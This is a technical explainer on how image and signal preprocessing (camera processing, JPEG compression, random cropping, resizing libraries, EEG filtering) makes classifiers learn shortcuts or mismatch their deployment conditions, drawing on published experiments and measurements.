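# How Preprocessing of Training Data Makes Classifiers Diverge from the Conditions They Are Used In

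## What preprocessing does to the data a classifier learns from

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a stretch of ground motion "earthquake" or "noise". Hardly any classifier works on data as a sensor recorded them. Cameras, file formats and engineers' code first resize, compress, filter, trim and rescale the recordings. Preprocessing means all such operations between the raw data and the model. Much of it is unavoidable, since most neural networks need inputs of a fixed size and a similar numerical range.

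A classifier learns from the processed data, so it can learn the effects of whatever the processing adds, removes or distorts, as well as the features of the objects or events it is meant to recognize. In deployment, when the trained model is put to use, it may receive data that was processed differently. This mismatch has caused problems for classifiers of photographs, speech, seismic records, brain signals and medical scans.

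### Why held-out data share the pipeline's flaws

A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm feeds the network labelled examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the network implements a fixed relationship between inputs and categories, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls a decision rule. Some rules fit only the training examples. To detect these, practitioners split the data at random before training, train the network on one part, and score it on the other, the held-out test set.

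A random split draws the training and test sets from the same distribution, which limits what the test can detect. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network scored well on held-out images with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location. At least three rules solve the original task (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller), and adding more images from the same source will never distinguish between them.

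When one pipeline prepares both the training and test data, it can leave the same artifacts in both. If the software saved every picture of one category in one file format, the test pictures of that category have that format too. The test score then measures only how well the classifier's learned rule works on data from that pipeline.

### From camera sensor to model input

A camera sensor measures only the intensity of light, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of colour filters, usually in the Bayer pattern. Half of the pixels then record green, a quarter red and a quarter blue (*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling*, 2025). Software fills in the two missing colours at each pixel by interpolating from its neighbours, a step known as demosaicing. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, 24 million of the 36 million colour values are therefore estimates.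 Mistakes in this step can go unnoticed. When Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, assumed the wrong filter pattern, the average error rose from 3.43 to 64.69 on a scale of 0 to 255, but the output was still a plausible picture with the wrong colours.

*Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the conventional sequence of processing steps in a camera: subtract the sensor's black level, correct defective pixels, demosaic, balance the colour channels to compensate for the tint of the light, correct the colours, and compress the range of brightness to what a screen can show. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), errors can accumulate and information can be lost over such a sequence, which harms later vision tasks.

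Cameras also store brightness on a curved scale. If light intensity runs from 0 to 1, the stored value is roughly the intensity raised to the power 1/2.2, which reserves more of the available levels for dark tones. This distorts brightness when software shrinks a picture by averaging the stored values of neighbouring pixels. Black and white average to a stored value of 0.5, which Birchfield calculates is only 21.8% of full brightness. The correct stored value for half of full brightness is 0.730. A picture of fine black and white stripes therefore gets darker when ordinary software shrinks it.

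Next the camera usually writes a JPEG file. The encoder separates brightness from colour, stores the colour in less detail, and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 cosine patterns, from coarse to fine, then divides each weight by an entry in a fixed table and rounds the result. Many of the fine patterns get a weight of zero. In one block that Birchfield measured, the four coarsest patterns held 83.1% of the energy, which is why the loss is hard to see. The quality factor, a setting from 1 to 100, controls how coarsely the weights are rounded. On a test image, quality 95 cut the file to a sixth of its raw size and quality 10 to about a fifty-seventh.

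Because the JPEG encoder rounds each block separately, small breaks appear at the block edges, every eight pixels. Anyone can see them at low quality, while at high quality they are invisible on a screen but still measurable. The cues that networks exploit include fine patterns that people can barely see, according to Geirhos and colleagues. PNG, the main alternative format, reproduces every pixel exactly and leaves no such grid, but its files are larger. A photograph of 115,200 raw bytes took 84,639 bytes as PNG and 11,034 as JPEG at quality 75.

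The last preprocessing steps depend on the model. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation lists them for the current default weights of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Software resizes the image so that its shorter side is 232 pixels (making the example 309 by 232), crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels, scales the values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts a fixed mean for each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a stored value of 128 reaches the network as about 0.07. Of the original 12 million pixels, 50,176 remain, and the crop alone removes about 30% of the resized image.

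### From electrode to model input

Recordings over time go through a similar sequence. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages from the brain. *TransformEEG* (2025), a paper on detecting Parkinson's disease, drops the first and last eight seconds of each recording, where the signal may drift. It then subtracts the constant voltage from each channel and applies a band-pass filter, which here keeps only oscillations between 1 and 45 cycles per second (hertz). Finally, it rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and cuts the recording into 16-second windows that overlap by a quarter. A five-minute recording yields 23 windows. Neighbouring windows share four seconds of signal, so splitting the windows at random between training and test sets puts some of the same signal in both.

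Another team may make different choices that are equally justified. *FEMBA on the Edge* (2026) uses a filter that passes 1 to 75 hertz, with a notch at 60 hertz to suppress power-line interference. It divides the recording into five-second windows that do not overlap and scales each channel by its quartiles, (x − q₂₅)/(q₇₅ − q₂₅), where q₂₅ and q₇₅ bound the middle half of the channel's values. This pipeline would preserve most brain activity at 50 hertz, which the other pipeline would largely remove.

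Sometimes preprocessing uses a dataset's annotations to decide where to cut each window. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026) cuts 188 samples, about half a second, from heart recordings, centred on the tall spike of each heartbeat, and takes the spike's position from the annotations. A hospital monitor has no annotations, so another program has to find the spike first. When that program is slightly off, the heartbeat is off-centre in the window, which never happened in the training data.

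### How a step does harm

Preprocessing can harm a classifier by creating a mismatch, by leaving a trace that gives away the label, or by destroying evidence.

A mismatch is a difference between training and deployment inputs that affects all classes alike. A small one arises if somebody confuses the two preprocessing recipes for ResNet-50. The recipe for the older weights resizes images to 256 pixels before the same 224-pixel crop, which makes every object about a tenth larger in the input than the newer recipe does. Both recipes produce a square of the right size, so the program runs without complaint even with the wrong one. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, there is no standard way to prepare an image; the right way depends on how the model was trained, and the wrong one may lower accuracy or give incorrect outputs. Resizing programs also differ, for instance in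 how much aliasing they allow (false coarse patterns that appear when software samples fine detail too sparsely).

A processing trace is a pattern that comes from a processing step rather than from the thing recorded. A trace in both classes is at worst a mismatch, but a trace in only one class predicts the label, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, created this kind of shortcut by pasting a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels into training images, at a position that depended on the class. Accuracy was almost perfect on test images with the same patches but far lower on clean ones. The drop was largest for vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, and smallest for convolutional networks, which build up from small local patterns. A real trace may be fainter than this artificial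 patch, or less reliably tied to the class. Still, the experiment shows that a trace can raise the held-out score, which makes this harm harder to notice than a mismatch.

Preprocessing can destroy information that a classifier needs. A band-pass filter with fixed limits may remove useful frequencies, so *NanoSleep* (2026), on classifying sleep stages, adjusts the limits during training. Scaling can also remove useful information. *Non-invasive Blood Glucose Estimation from Wearable Physiological Signals* (2026) subtracts the mean of each four-second window and divides by the window's standard deviation to steady the amplitude. This formula turns both 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30 into −1.22, 0, 1.22. If the label depends on the size of the signal, no later step can recover the difference.

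Processing an input cannot add information about its label, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. If x is the raw input, z the processed input and y the label, then I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that, with two classes, an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities never has a lower expected error rate on z than on x.

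Real classifiers have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of examples, and here the same authors find a good argument for preprocessing. They model the two classes as overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions and assign each new point to the nearer of the two estimated centres. With N training examples per class, the error is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

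where S measures how far apart the classes lie and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With S = 1, N = 100 and d = 1,000, the formula gives an error of 34%. Suppose a processing step cuts the data to 100 dimensions and keeps the whole difference between the classes. The error falls to 21%, against a floor of 16% for the ideal classifier. Everything hangs on keeping the difference, which Turgeman and Tirer can guarantee in their model and an engineer choosing a filter usually cannot. Their analysis also assumes that training and deployment data have the same distribution. Better scores are not the only consideration either: in EEG work, as *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* insists, steps that raise them must not cost the model its interpretability or practical use.

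### What makes a feature a shortcut

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition. They split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s. With y again for the target, the two parts satisfy

P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c) in training,

P(y | c, s) = P(y | c) in deployment.

During training, the spurious feature s adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides, but during deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on s.

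Their own application is predicting which optimisation algorithm will do better on a given problem. They stretched the numerical values of the test problems in a way that doesn't affect certain algorithms, so the right answers stayed the same. This changed some spurious features the model used, and its R², a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model without those features scored 0.45 both before and after, so it did better than the first model on the stretched problems.

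Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has not settled on a definition of a shortcut. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if it fails when the data change, others if its link to the label is not causal, and others if tiny deliberate changes to the input can overturn it. Li and colleagues assume that the core feature completely determines the label, so s adds no information and the first condition of Tanaka and colleagues can never hold. A network may still prefer s because it is easier to learn. In an experiment with coloured digits, the network learned colour early in training and the shape of the digit only later. For practical purposes it is safer to count both cases, and to call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but does not do so reliably in deployment.

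Suppose a team wants to detect AI-generated images and collects 1,000 real photographs, all JPEG files, and 1,000 fakes, all PNG files straight from the generator. A rule based only on compression, which labels an image "real" if its pixels show the JPEG grid and "fake" otherwise, would classify all 2,000 images correctly. If the team had held out 200 of each kind for testing, the rule would have classified those 400 correctly too.

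The team then installs the detector on a website that converts every upload to JPEG. Every image therefore shows the grid, and the detector always outputs "real". On a sample of 500 real and 500 fake images, its accuracy is 50% and it catches none of the fakes, whereas tossing a coin would catch about half. If only 5% of uploads were fake, accuracy would be 95%, but the detector would still miss every fake. The example fits the formal definition if some fakes are so good that, judging by the content of the picture alone, real and fake are equally likely. For those images, the grid determines the answer with certainty in training but provides no information on the website.

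*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a small network can learn a rule like this one. The network's true task requires combining two inputs, but a simpler feature also predicts the label. When that feature's correlation with the label is as strong as it can be, as in the invented example, it inevitably dominates and suppresses the true signal. The proof doesn't cover photographs or large networks, so experiments are needed to find out whether the same happens there.

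The team wanted a detector whose output changes when the target changes, but not when only the processing changes. The compression rule does the reverse, since its output stays the same when a fake JPEG replaces a real one and changes when a fake is saved as a JPEG.

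## Random cropping makes objects larger in training than in use

Standard software for training image classifiers prepares training and test images differently by design, and as a side effect objects look larger in training than in testing. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated how much larger, and showed that the mismatch lowered a widely used network's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

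The difference comes from augmentation, which randomly changes training examples to make the classifier insensitive to those changes. Examples include crops, flips, added noise and, for signals, shifts of the time window. Photographs are usually augmented with random resized cropping (RandomResizedCrop in PyTorch). Each time a photograph comes up in training, the program picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of its area and resizes that rectangle to a fixed square, typically 224 by 224 pixels. The network may get a close-up of a dog's head in one round and the whole dog on a lawn in another, so it has to learn features that work for both.

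The older ResNet-50 recipe resizes each test image to 256 pixels and then takes the central 224-pixel crop. This works because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

### Deriving the size ratio

Suppose a square photograph is W pixels wide and contains an object r pixels wide. In training, the program picks a square region of side σW, where σ is a random fraction, and resizes it to K by K pixels. This multiplies every length by K/(σW), so the object reaches the network with a width of

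r_train = rK / (σW).

In testing, the program resizes the whole photograph to T by T pixels before it crops. Cropping doesn't change the size of anything, so the width is

r_test = rT / W.

Dividing the test width by the training width gives

r_test / r_train = σT / K.

The ratio does not depend on W, so the mismatch is the same for small and large photographs. With T = 256 and K = 224, the ratio is 1.14σ.

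To find the average, we need the distribution of σ. The program draws the area of the region at random, not its side, so σ² is uniform between 0.28² (about 0.08) and 1. This makes large values of σ more likely than small ones. The probability density is 2σ/(1 − 0.28²), and the mean works out as

E[σ] = (2/3) × (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71.

Multiplying the average σ, about 0.71, by 256/224 gives about 0.8, so an object in a test image is on average a fifth smaller than the same object in training. For the smallest crops, where σ = 0.28, the ratio is 0.32, so the test object is about a third as large. The object is larger in testing when σ is above 0.875, but only about a quarter of training crops are that big. A dog 100 pixels wide in a 500-pixel photograph is 51 pixels wide in testing. In training it is 63 pixels wide when σ = 0.71 and 160 when σ = 0.28.

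This difference in size matters because convolutional networks have no built-in way to handle it. They respond predictably when an object moves across the image, but they have to learn from examples what it looks like at each scale.

### Why larger test images help, up to a point

If objects appear too small in testing, larger test images should help. Touvron and colleagues scaled up the resize and the crop together, so that the same part of the photograph stayed in view. If objects appear 0.8 times as large in testing as in training, the test size has to grow by a factor of 1.25, from 224 to 280 pixels, to make up the difference.

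They tried this with a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best size for the unmodified network was 288 pixels, close to the prediction:

| Test size (pixels) | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| 224 | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| 288 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 448 | 76.6% | 78.4% |

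Accuracy was lower at 448 pixels than at 224. One reason is that the correction overshot, since the formula now gives an average ratio of 1.6. The other involves the size of the grids that the network's final convolutional layers output. There are 2,048 of these grids, and each contains numbers, called activations, that record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. The network averages each grid to a single number (average pooling), and a last layer computes the class scores from these averages. The grids are 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image, 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel image, and only 2 by 2 for a 64-pixel image.

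A pooled activation varies less when it averages many positions than when it averages a few. When Touvron and colleagues cut the test size from 224 to 64 pixels, the share of pooled activations that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. Larger images had the opposite effect. Both changes give the last layer values in a range it was not trained on. Enlarging the test images therefore corrects the size of the objects but also changes the pooled activations.

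Touvron and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning the end of the network, which means training it a little further. They used the same training photographs but prepared them with the test recipe at the new size. They adjusted only the last layer and the batch normalization (a step that keeps activations in a standard range) just before the pooling. The best accuracy rose to 79.0%, and the best test size rose to 384 pixels. A simpler fix, which used a formula to restore the overall distribution of the pooled values, hardly helped.

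A control experiment supports the explanation. Touvron and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with random crops of a fixed size, which removes most of the size mismatch. Larger test images then raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points, at 256 pixels, and at 384 pixels accuracy was 2.9 points lower than at 224. But the network's accuracy at 224 pixels was only 74.6%, against 77.0% with random resized cropping, so giving up the augmentation lowered accuracy more than the mismatch had.

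In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) tested why random resized cropping improves accuracy, using the smaller ResNet-18. The augmentation raised accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%. Shifting the images by up to 30% without changing their size raised it to 69.1%, and adding random sizes to the shifts raised it only to 69.3%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from varying the position of objects, not from the changes in size that cause the mismatch.

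Using larger regions did not noticeably improve accuracy when Bouchacourt and colleagues changed how often the program drew each size. When the regions covered 92% of the photograph on average, accuracy was 69.3%, slightly worse than with the default, because the training images varied too little. With an average of 69%, accuracy was 70.2%, practically the same as the default. Very small regions, covering 16% on average, lowered it to 63.7%, about as low as with no augmentation.

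Training and testing at different sizes has worked better. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) follows a newer PyTorch recipe that trains at 176 pixels and tests at 224. With the 232-pixel resize that PyTorch now specifies for ResNet-50, the average ratio is 0.71 × 232/176, or about 0.93, which removes most of the mismatch. Training on smaller images also takes less compute.

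### Crops that make the label wrong

Random cropping can do more damage when it removes the evidence for the label than when it only changes an object's apparent size, which leaves the label correct. For example, a crop from a photograph labelled "academic gown" may contain only the graduate's mortarboard, but the network is still trained to output "academic gown" for it.

Some classes remain recognizable in smaller crops than others. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, tested six trained networks on smaller and smaller crops. Averaged over all ImageNet classes, the crops remained recognizable until they covered less than about 30% of the image. For some classes 8% was enough, but for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. Since training uses the same crop settings for every class, some classes get many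 training examples that no longer show what the label names.

Balestriero and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks with different limits on the smallest crop, from 100% of the image down to the usual 8%. Average accuracy improved as the limit went down, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The loss of accuracy can carry over when somebody reuses the network for another task. On iNaturalist, a dataset of 10,000 species, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% because of cropping during training on ImageNet.

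The share of classes that random cropping fails to improve depends on the network. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, it was 4.5% for ResNet-50, 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. Lost evidence cannot be the only reason a training method favours some classes over others, because weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and does not change the images, also lowered accuracy on some classes.

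Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping images from the classes whose accuracy it reduces, but accuracy on those classes fell just as fast as before.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, which teaches the network to output "car" for wheels and lowers accuracy on the class "wheel". The car photographs need milder cropping because the misleading examples come from them. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped doesn't help.

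They also found that much of the reported harm was an artifact of the labels. ImageNet gives each image only one label, even when several are correct. It has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", although 87% of the images that fit one label also fit the other. Stronger cropping can switch the network's answer from one correct label to the other, which then counts as an error. When Kirichenko and colleagues scored the networks against labels that listed every acceptable answer, the average loss of accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. The strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy on "barn spider", the most striking example from 2022.

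Real errors remained, however. Among the confusions that cropping made worse in the most affected classes, 53% were between similar but distinct things, such as frying pans and woks, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by finding the classes that the network wrongly output more often as cropping got stronger, and cropping the training images of those classes less. Adjusting 50 of the 1,000 classes raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Exempting the harmed classes instead, as in the 2022 experiment, lowered the group's accuracy to 43.0%. Milder cropping for every class raised it to 59.1% but lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points, so the targeted method recovered a little under half of the accuracy that the group had lost to stronger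 cropping.

*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) extended the class-by-class measurements to two datasets of much smaller images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats training as a two-player game and reports that, on five datasets, this limited how much augmentation widened the range of accuracies across classes. For ordinary use, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' errors on each class, since average accuracy can hide these differences.

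### A script that should not be cropped or mirrored

Random cropping helps most ImageNet classes and harms a few, but the standard recipe can be a bad choice altogether for other kinds of images. In *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation*, Niaz, Alper and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize signs in cuneiform, an ancient script pressed into clay with a wedge-shaped stylus. One of their benchmarks has 187 signs and only 3,611 training images, each already cropped tightly around a single sign.

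A ResNet-18 reached 58.72% accuracy when each image was only resized to 224 by 224 pixels. With random resized cropping and random mirroring in training, and the usual central crop in testing, it reached 33.99%. Accuracy fell most for signs with fewer than 50 training examples, from 46.1% to 20.4%. The accuracy of a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled cuneiform images also fell, from 58.2% to 40.9%.

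The comparison shows that the photographic recipe was wrong for this material, but not which part of it was responsible. Random cropping can cut off wedges that distinguish one sign from another, and it makes signs larger in training than in testing. Mirroring changes the geometry of a sign, which is why Niaz and colleagues avoided it in their main experiments. The central crop removes evidence from the test images, keeping only 44% of the width of a sign that is twice as wide as it is tall. The proportions differ too, because direct resizing squeezes every sign into a square and central cropping doesn't. Niaz and colleagues changed all of this at once, so the 25-point difference cannot be divided among the causes.

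### Resolution in newer vision models

The mismatch also affects vision transformers. In *Spread Too Thin*, Bruce (2026) tested eleven public ones, all ImageNet classifiers built on designs from 2021 to 2024. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, so a larger image has more patches. With about twice as many patches as in training, seven of the eleven became more accurate without any adjustment. Bruce links this to the effect that Touvron and colleagues described. Larger objects are probably only part of the reason, because the larger inputs also contained more detail from the original photographs. When Bruce enlarged the finished 224-pixel input to 320 pixels, which adds no detail, DeiT-S, a small model in the group, lost 1.2 points of accuracy.

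At sixteen times the patches, every model was worse than at its training size. DeiT-S fell from 79.9% to 41.2% on photographs resized to 896 pixels. Here the opposing effect lies in attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different patches. It computes a score for each patch and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A 224-pixel image has 196 patches and an 896-pixel image has 3,136, so if the scores stay in the same range, the weight on any one relevant patch shrinks. Bruce counteracted this by multiplying all scores by

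ln N / ln N_train,

where N is the number of patches plus any extra tokens the model uses. For DeiT-S at 896 pixels the factor is 1.52, and it raised accuracy to 60.0% with no further training. Across the eleven models, the median recovery was a third of the lost accuracy.

Some newer encoders, networks that turn images into features for other programs to use, are trained to handle different resolutions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one trained mostly at 256 pixels, then in an extra phase on crops of mixed sizes, for which the paper cites Touvron and colleagues. After that phase, its local features improved as images grew, and they looked stable even above 4,000 pixels, though the training maximum was 768. *What DINO saw* (2026) also found that the features of DINOv3 and its predecessor hold up well in larger images. The experimental encoders built for that paper could tell an animal's head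 from its body at different image sizes only if they had been trained at several scales. Much of this evidence comes from looking at pictures of the features, so it doesn't measure any remaining mismatch.

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, now cut each image into a number of tiles, or a grid of patches, that depends on its size, instead of forcing every image into one fixed square. This preserves detail, but the layout can change abruptly when the size changes by a single pixel. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width. Answers switched between right and wrong more often when that pixel changed the layout than when it didn't, by an average of 5.59 percentage points across seven models and four sets of questions.

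To separate the effect of the layout from that of the pixels, Lin and colleagues also switched the layout while keeping the image fixed. In all four model families they tested this way, switching the layout changed more answers than altering the image under a fixed layout. The visual input often still contained the correct answer. In 59.3% of 300 errors caused by the layout, the model could transcribe the answer from the same input once the researchers told it what to read. Using one layout for both images of a pair made the answers more consistent, but slightly less accurate for one of the four families, whichever layout the researchers chose.

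## When the deployed system resizes or decodes images differently

Two programs can follow the same recipe, such as "resize to 256 pixels, then crop the central 224", and still give a network different pixels. The recipe doesn't specify how to calculate the new pixels, and software libraries do this differently. Teams often train with one library and deploy with another, because the phone or camera chip that runs the finished model may not support the training software. This creates a mismatch between training and deployment, or a processing trace if only one class went through the other library.

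### How resizing computes new pixels

To shrink an image, a program lays a coarser grid over it and calculates each new pixel from old pixels nearby. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the closer ones more weight. Along a single row, a new pixel that lies a fraction t of the way from a pixel of value a to its neighbour of value b gets the value

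(1 − t)a + tb.

Bicubic interpolation fits a smooth curved surface through 16 pixels. It can overshoot, producing values below 0 or above 255 that the program must clip. Area averaging takes the mean of all the original pixels that the new pixel covers.

Suppose a program halves the length of a row of pixels that alternates 0, 255, 0, 255. Each new pixel lies midway between two old ones, so nearest neighbour has to break a tie. Taking the first pixel of each pair makes the whole row 0, or black, while taking the second makes it 255, or white. Averaging each pair gives 127.5 everywhere, which also loses the stripes but keeps the average value. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, used nearest neighbour to shrink a test pattern of 6 by 6 pixels to 3 by 3. The result was entirely black in Pillow, Python's usual image library, and entirely white in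 OpenCV, a computer vision library.

Aliasing appears when the shrinking factor doesn't quite match the pattern of alternating black and white pixels. With a factor of 2.1 instead of 2, nearest neighbour picks ten black pixels in a row, then ten white ones, and so on, so the small picture has broad bands that were not in the original.

To prevent this, a program has to smooth the image first, which removes detail too fine for the new grid. In practice, the more it shrinks the image, the more of the old pixels it has to average for each new one. Ordinary bilinear interpolation doesn't adapt in this way. If a program uses it to shrink a row that repeats 0, 0, 0, 255 to a quarter of its length, the centre of each new pixel falls between the second and third pixels of a group. The program uses only those two, so it outputs 0 and loses the bright pixels. If the bright pixels were in second place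 (0, 255, 0, 0), the output would be 127.5, twice the true average. Widening the weighted average to eight pixels gives the correct value, 63.75, for both rows.

### Which libraries smooth before shrinking

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that Pillow averaged over a wider area of the original image the more it shrank the image. OpenCV and the main neural network frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, did not do this by default.

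Parmar and colleagues were studying the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score for image generators that compares the features a trained classifier computes for two sets of images. A score of 0 means the features have the same average and spread. They shrank one set of face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels in several ways and compared each result with Pillow's bicubic version. Pillow's bilinear version scored 0.64, the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions 4.3, and nearest neighbour 7.4. Faces from StyleGAN2, a strong image generator of the time, scored 2.98 against the real photographs when Pillow's bicubic method shrank both sets. Switching from Pillow to PyTorch or TensorFlow therefore changed the features more than replacing the real faces with artificial ones. The score doesn't measure classification accuracy, but a classifier computes its answers from features like these.

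Resizing functions still differ in their defaults. The usual PyTorch function for resizing images, described in PyTorch's *Resize*, has smoothed by default since torchvision 0.17. Before that, it smoothed Pillow images but not tensors, the numerical arrays that networks work on, so the same line of code could give two results. A lower-level function, described in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, still smooths only if the user turns smoothing on. It also offers one version of nearest neighbour that matches OpenCV and another that matches Pillow.

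TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize*, as documented for version 2.0, and *tf.keras.ops.image.resize* both leave smoothing off by default. OpenCV defaults to bilinear interpolation, although its *Geometric Transformations of Images* recommends area averaging for shrinking images. The documentation for the OpenCV 5.0 pre-release has the same default and advice.

A developer building a deployment pipeline in OpenCV described this difference in a forum post, *Anti-aliased downscaling in opencv for ML preprocessing, is it possible?* The developer reported being unable to get OpenCV to closely match the downscaled images that Pillow and torchvision produced. The results became similar, though not identical, only when the developer turned off smoothing in torchvision.

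### What the differences cost

Before resizing a JPEG, a program has to decode it by adding up the cosine patterns in each block to recover the pixels. Decoders can recover slightly different pixels from the same file because some use a faster approximation and they round differently. Some hardware decoders also output a video format that, like JPEG, stores colour in less detail than brightness. Converting this back to red, green and blue changes the values slightly.

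*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of such differences by training more than 20 vision networks, each with one fixed pipeline, and then changing one step at a time. It tested four decoders (Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and Nvidia's DALI), eleven resize methods (six from Pillow and five from OpenCV) and a conversion to the video colour format and back.

They also changed steps inside and after the model. One change was to the rounding rule in max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small window of a grid. In ResNet-50, this layer moves a three-wide window two positions at a time across a grid 112 positions wide, with one position of padding on each side. The output is 56 positions wide if the software rounds down and 57 if it rounds up, and chips differ in which they support. The other changes were storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, enlarging internal grids by a different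 method, and adding or omitting one pixel when calculating the boxes around detected objects.

The table shows the drops in score for a ResNet-50 classifier, which started at 76.39% accuracy, and for Faster R-CNN, an object detector built on ResNet-50. The detector started at 37.36 mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on both the labels and the positions of the boxes it predicts.

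| Change in deployment | Classification loss (points) | Detection loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, average | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resize method, average | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resize method, worst case | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Rounding in max pooling | 1.24 | 3.14 |
| Enlarging internal grids | not applicable | 1.66 |
| Box calculation | not applicable | 2.39 |
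| All combined | 3.95 | 10.67 |

For these two networks, colour conversion and 8-bit numbers have negligible effects, and the decoder has a negligible effect on detection. Resizing and pooling have larger effects. A loss of 3.95 points leaves ResNet-50 less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34 when ResNet-34 is undisturbed.

The combined figures in *SysNoise* are for a bad case, in which every step differs at once, and they are close to the sum of the worst individual losses. In detection, about two thirds of that sum comes from steps inside or after the model, so preprocessing accounts for only a minority of the combined detection loss, the paper's most striking figure.

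Other networks were sensitive to different changes. Changing the resize method lowered the accuracy of MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, by 4.0 points on average and 9.3 at worst, while EfficientNet-B4, a much larger network, lost 0.45 points on average. Colour conversion was harmless for ResNet-50 but lowered the accuracy of three Swin transformers by about a point.

The evidence on decoders is less consistent. Wang and colleagues tested trained networks on ImageNet-S, their version of ImageNet with several decoders and resize methods. ResNet-50's accuracy was nearly identical with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, but differed by about 0.7 points with DALI. This fits the result in the table, where the *SysNoise* classifiers had been trained on images decoded with DALI and lost about the same accuracy with each of the other three decoders. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues,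 however, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images. A team therefore can't assume that two decoders are interchangeable and should test the pair it uses.

Some general methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem. Stronger augmentation reduced the accuracy loss from some changes but increased it from others. TENT, a method that adapts a network to the test images as they arrive, raised ResNet-50's loss from a changed decoder from 0.98 to 4.81 points. The researchers suspect that the differences are too small for this kind of correction, so it does more harm than good.

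Mixed training, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, worked better, and *SysNoise* reports the same results. During training, the program repeatedly picks a resize method at random from a set of six. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear method reached 76.6% accuracy when tested with that method but 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest neighbour. With mixed training, accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% for all six methods. Mixing three decoders had a similar effect, with accuracy between 76.4% and 76.5% for each.

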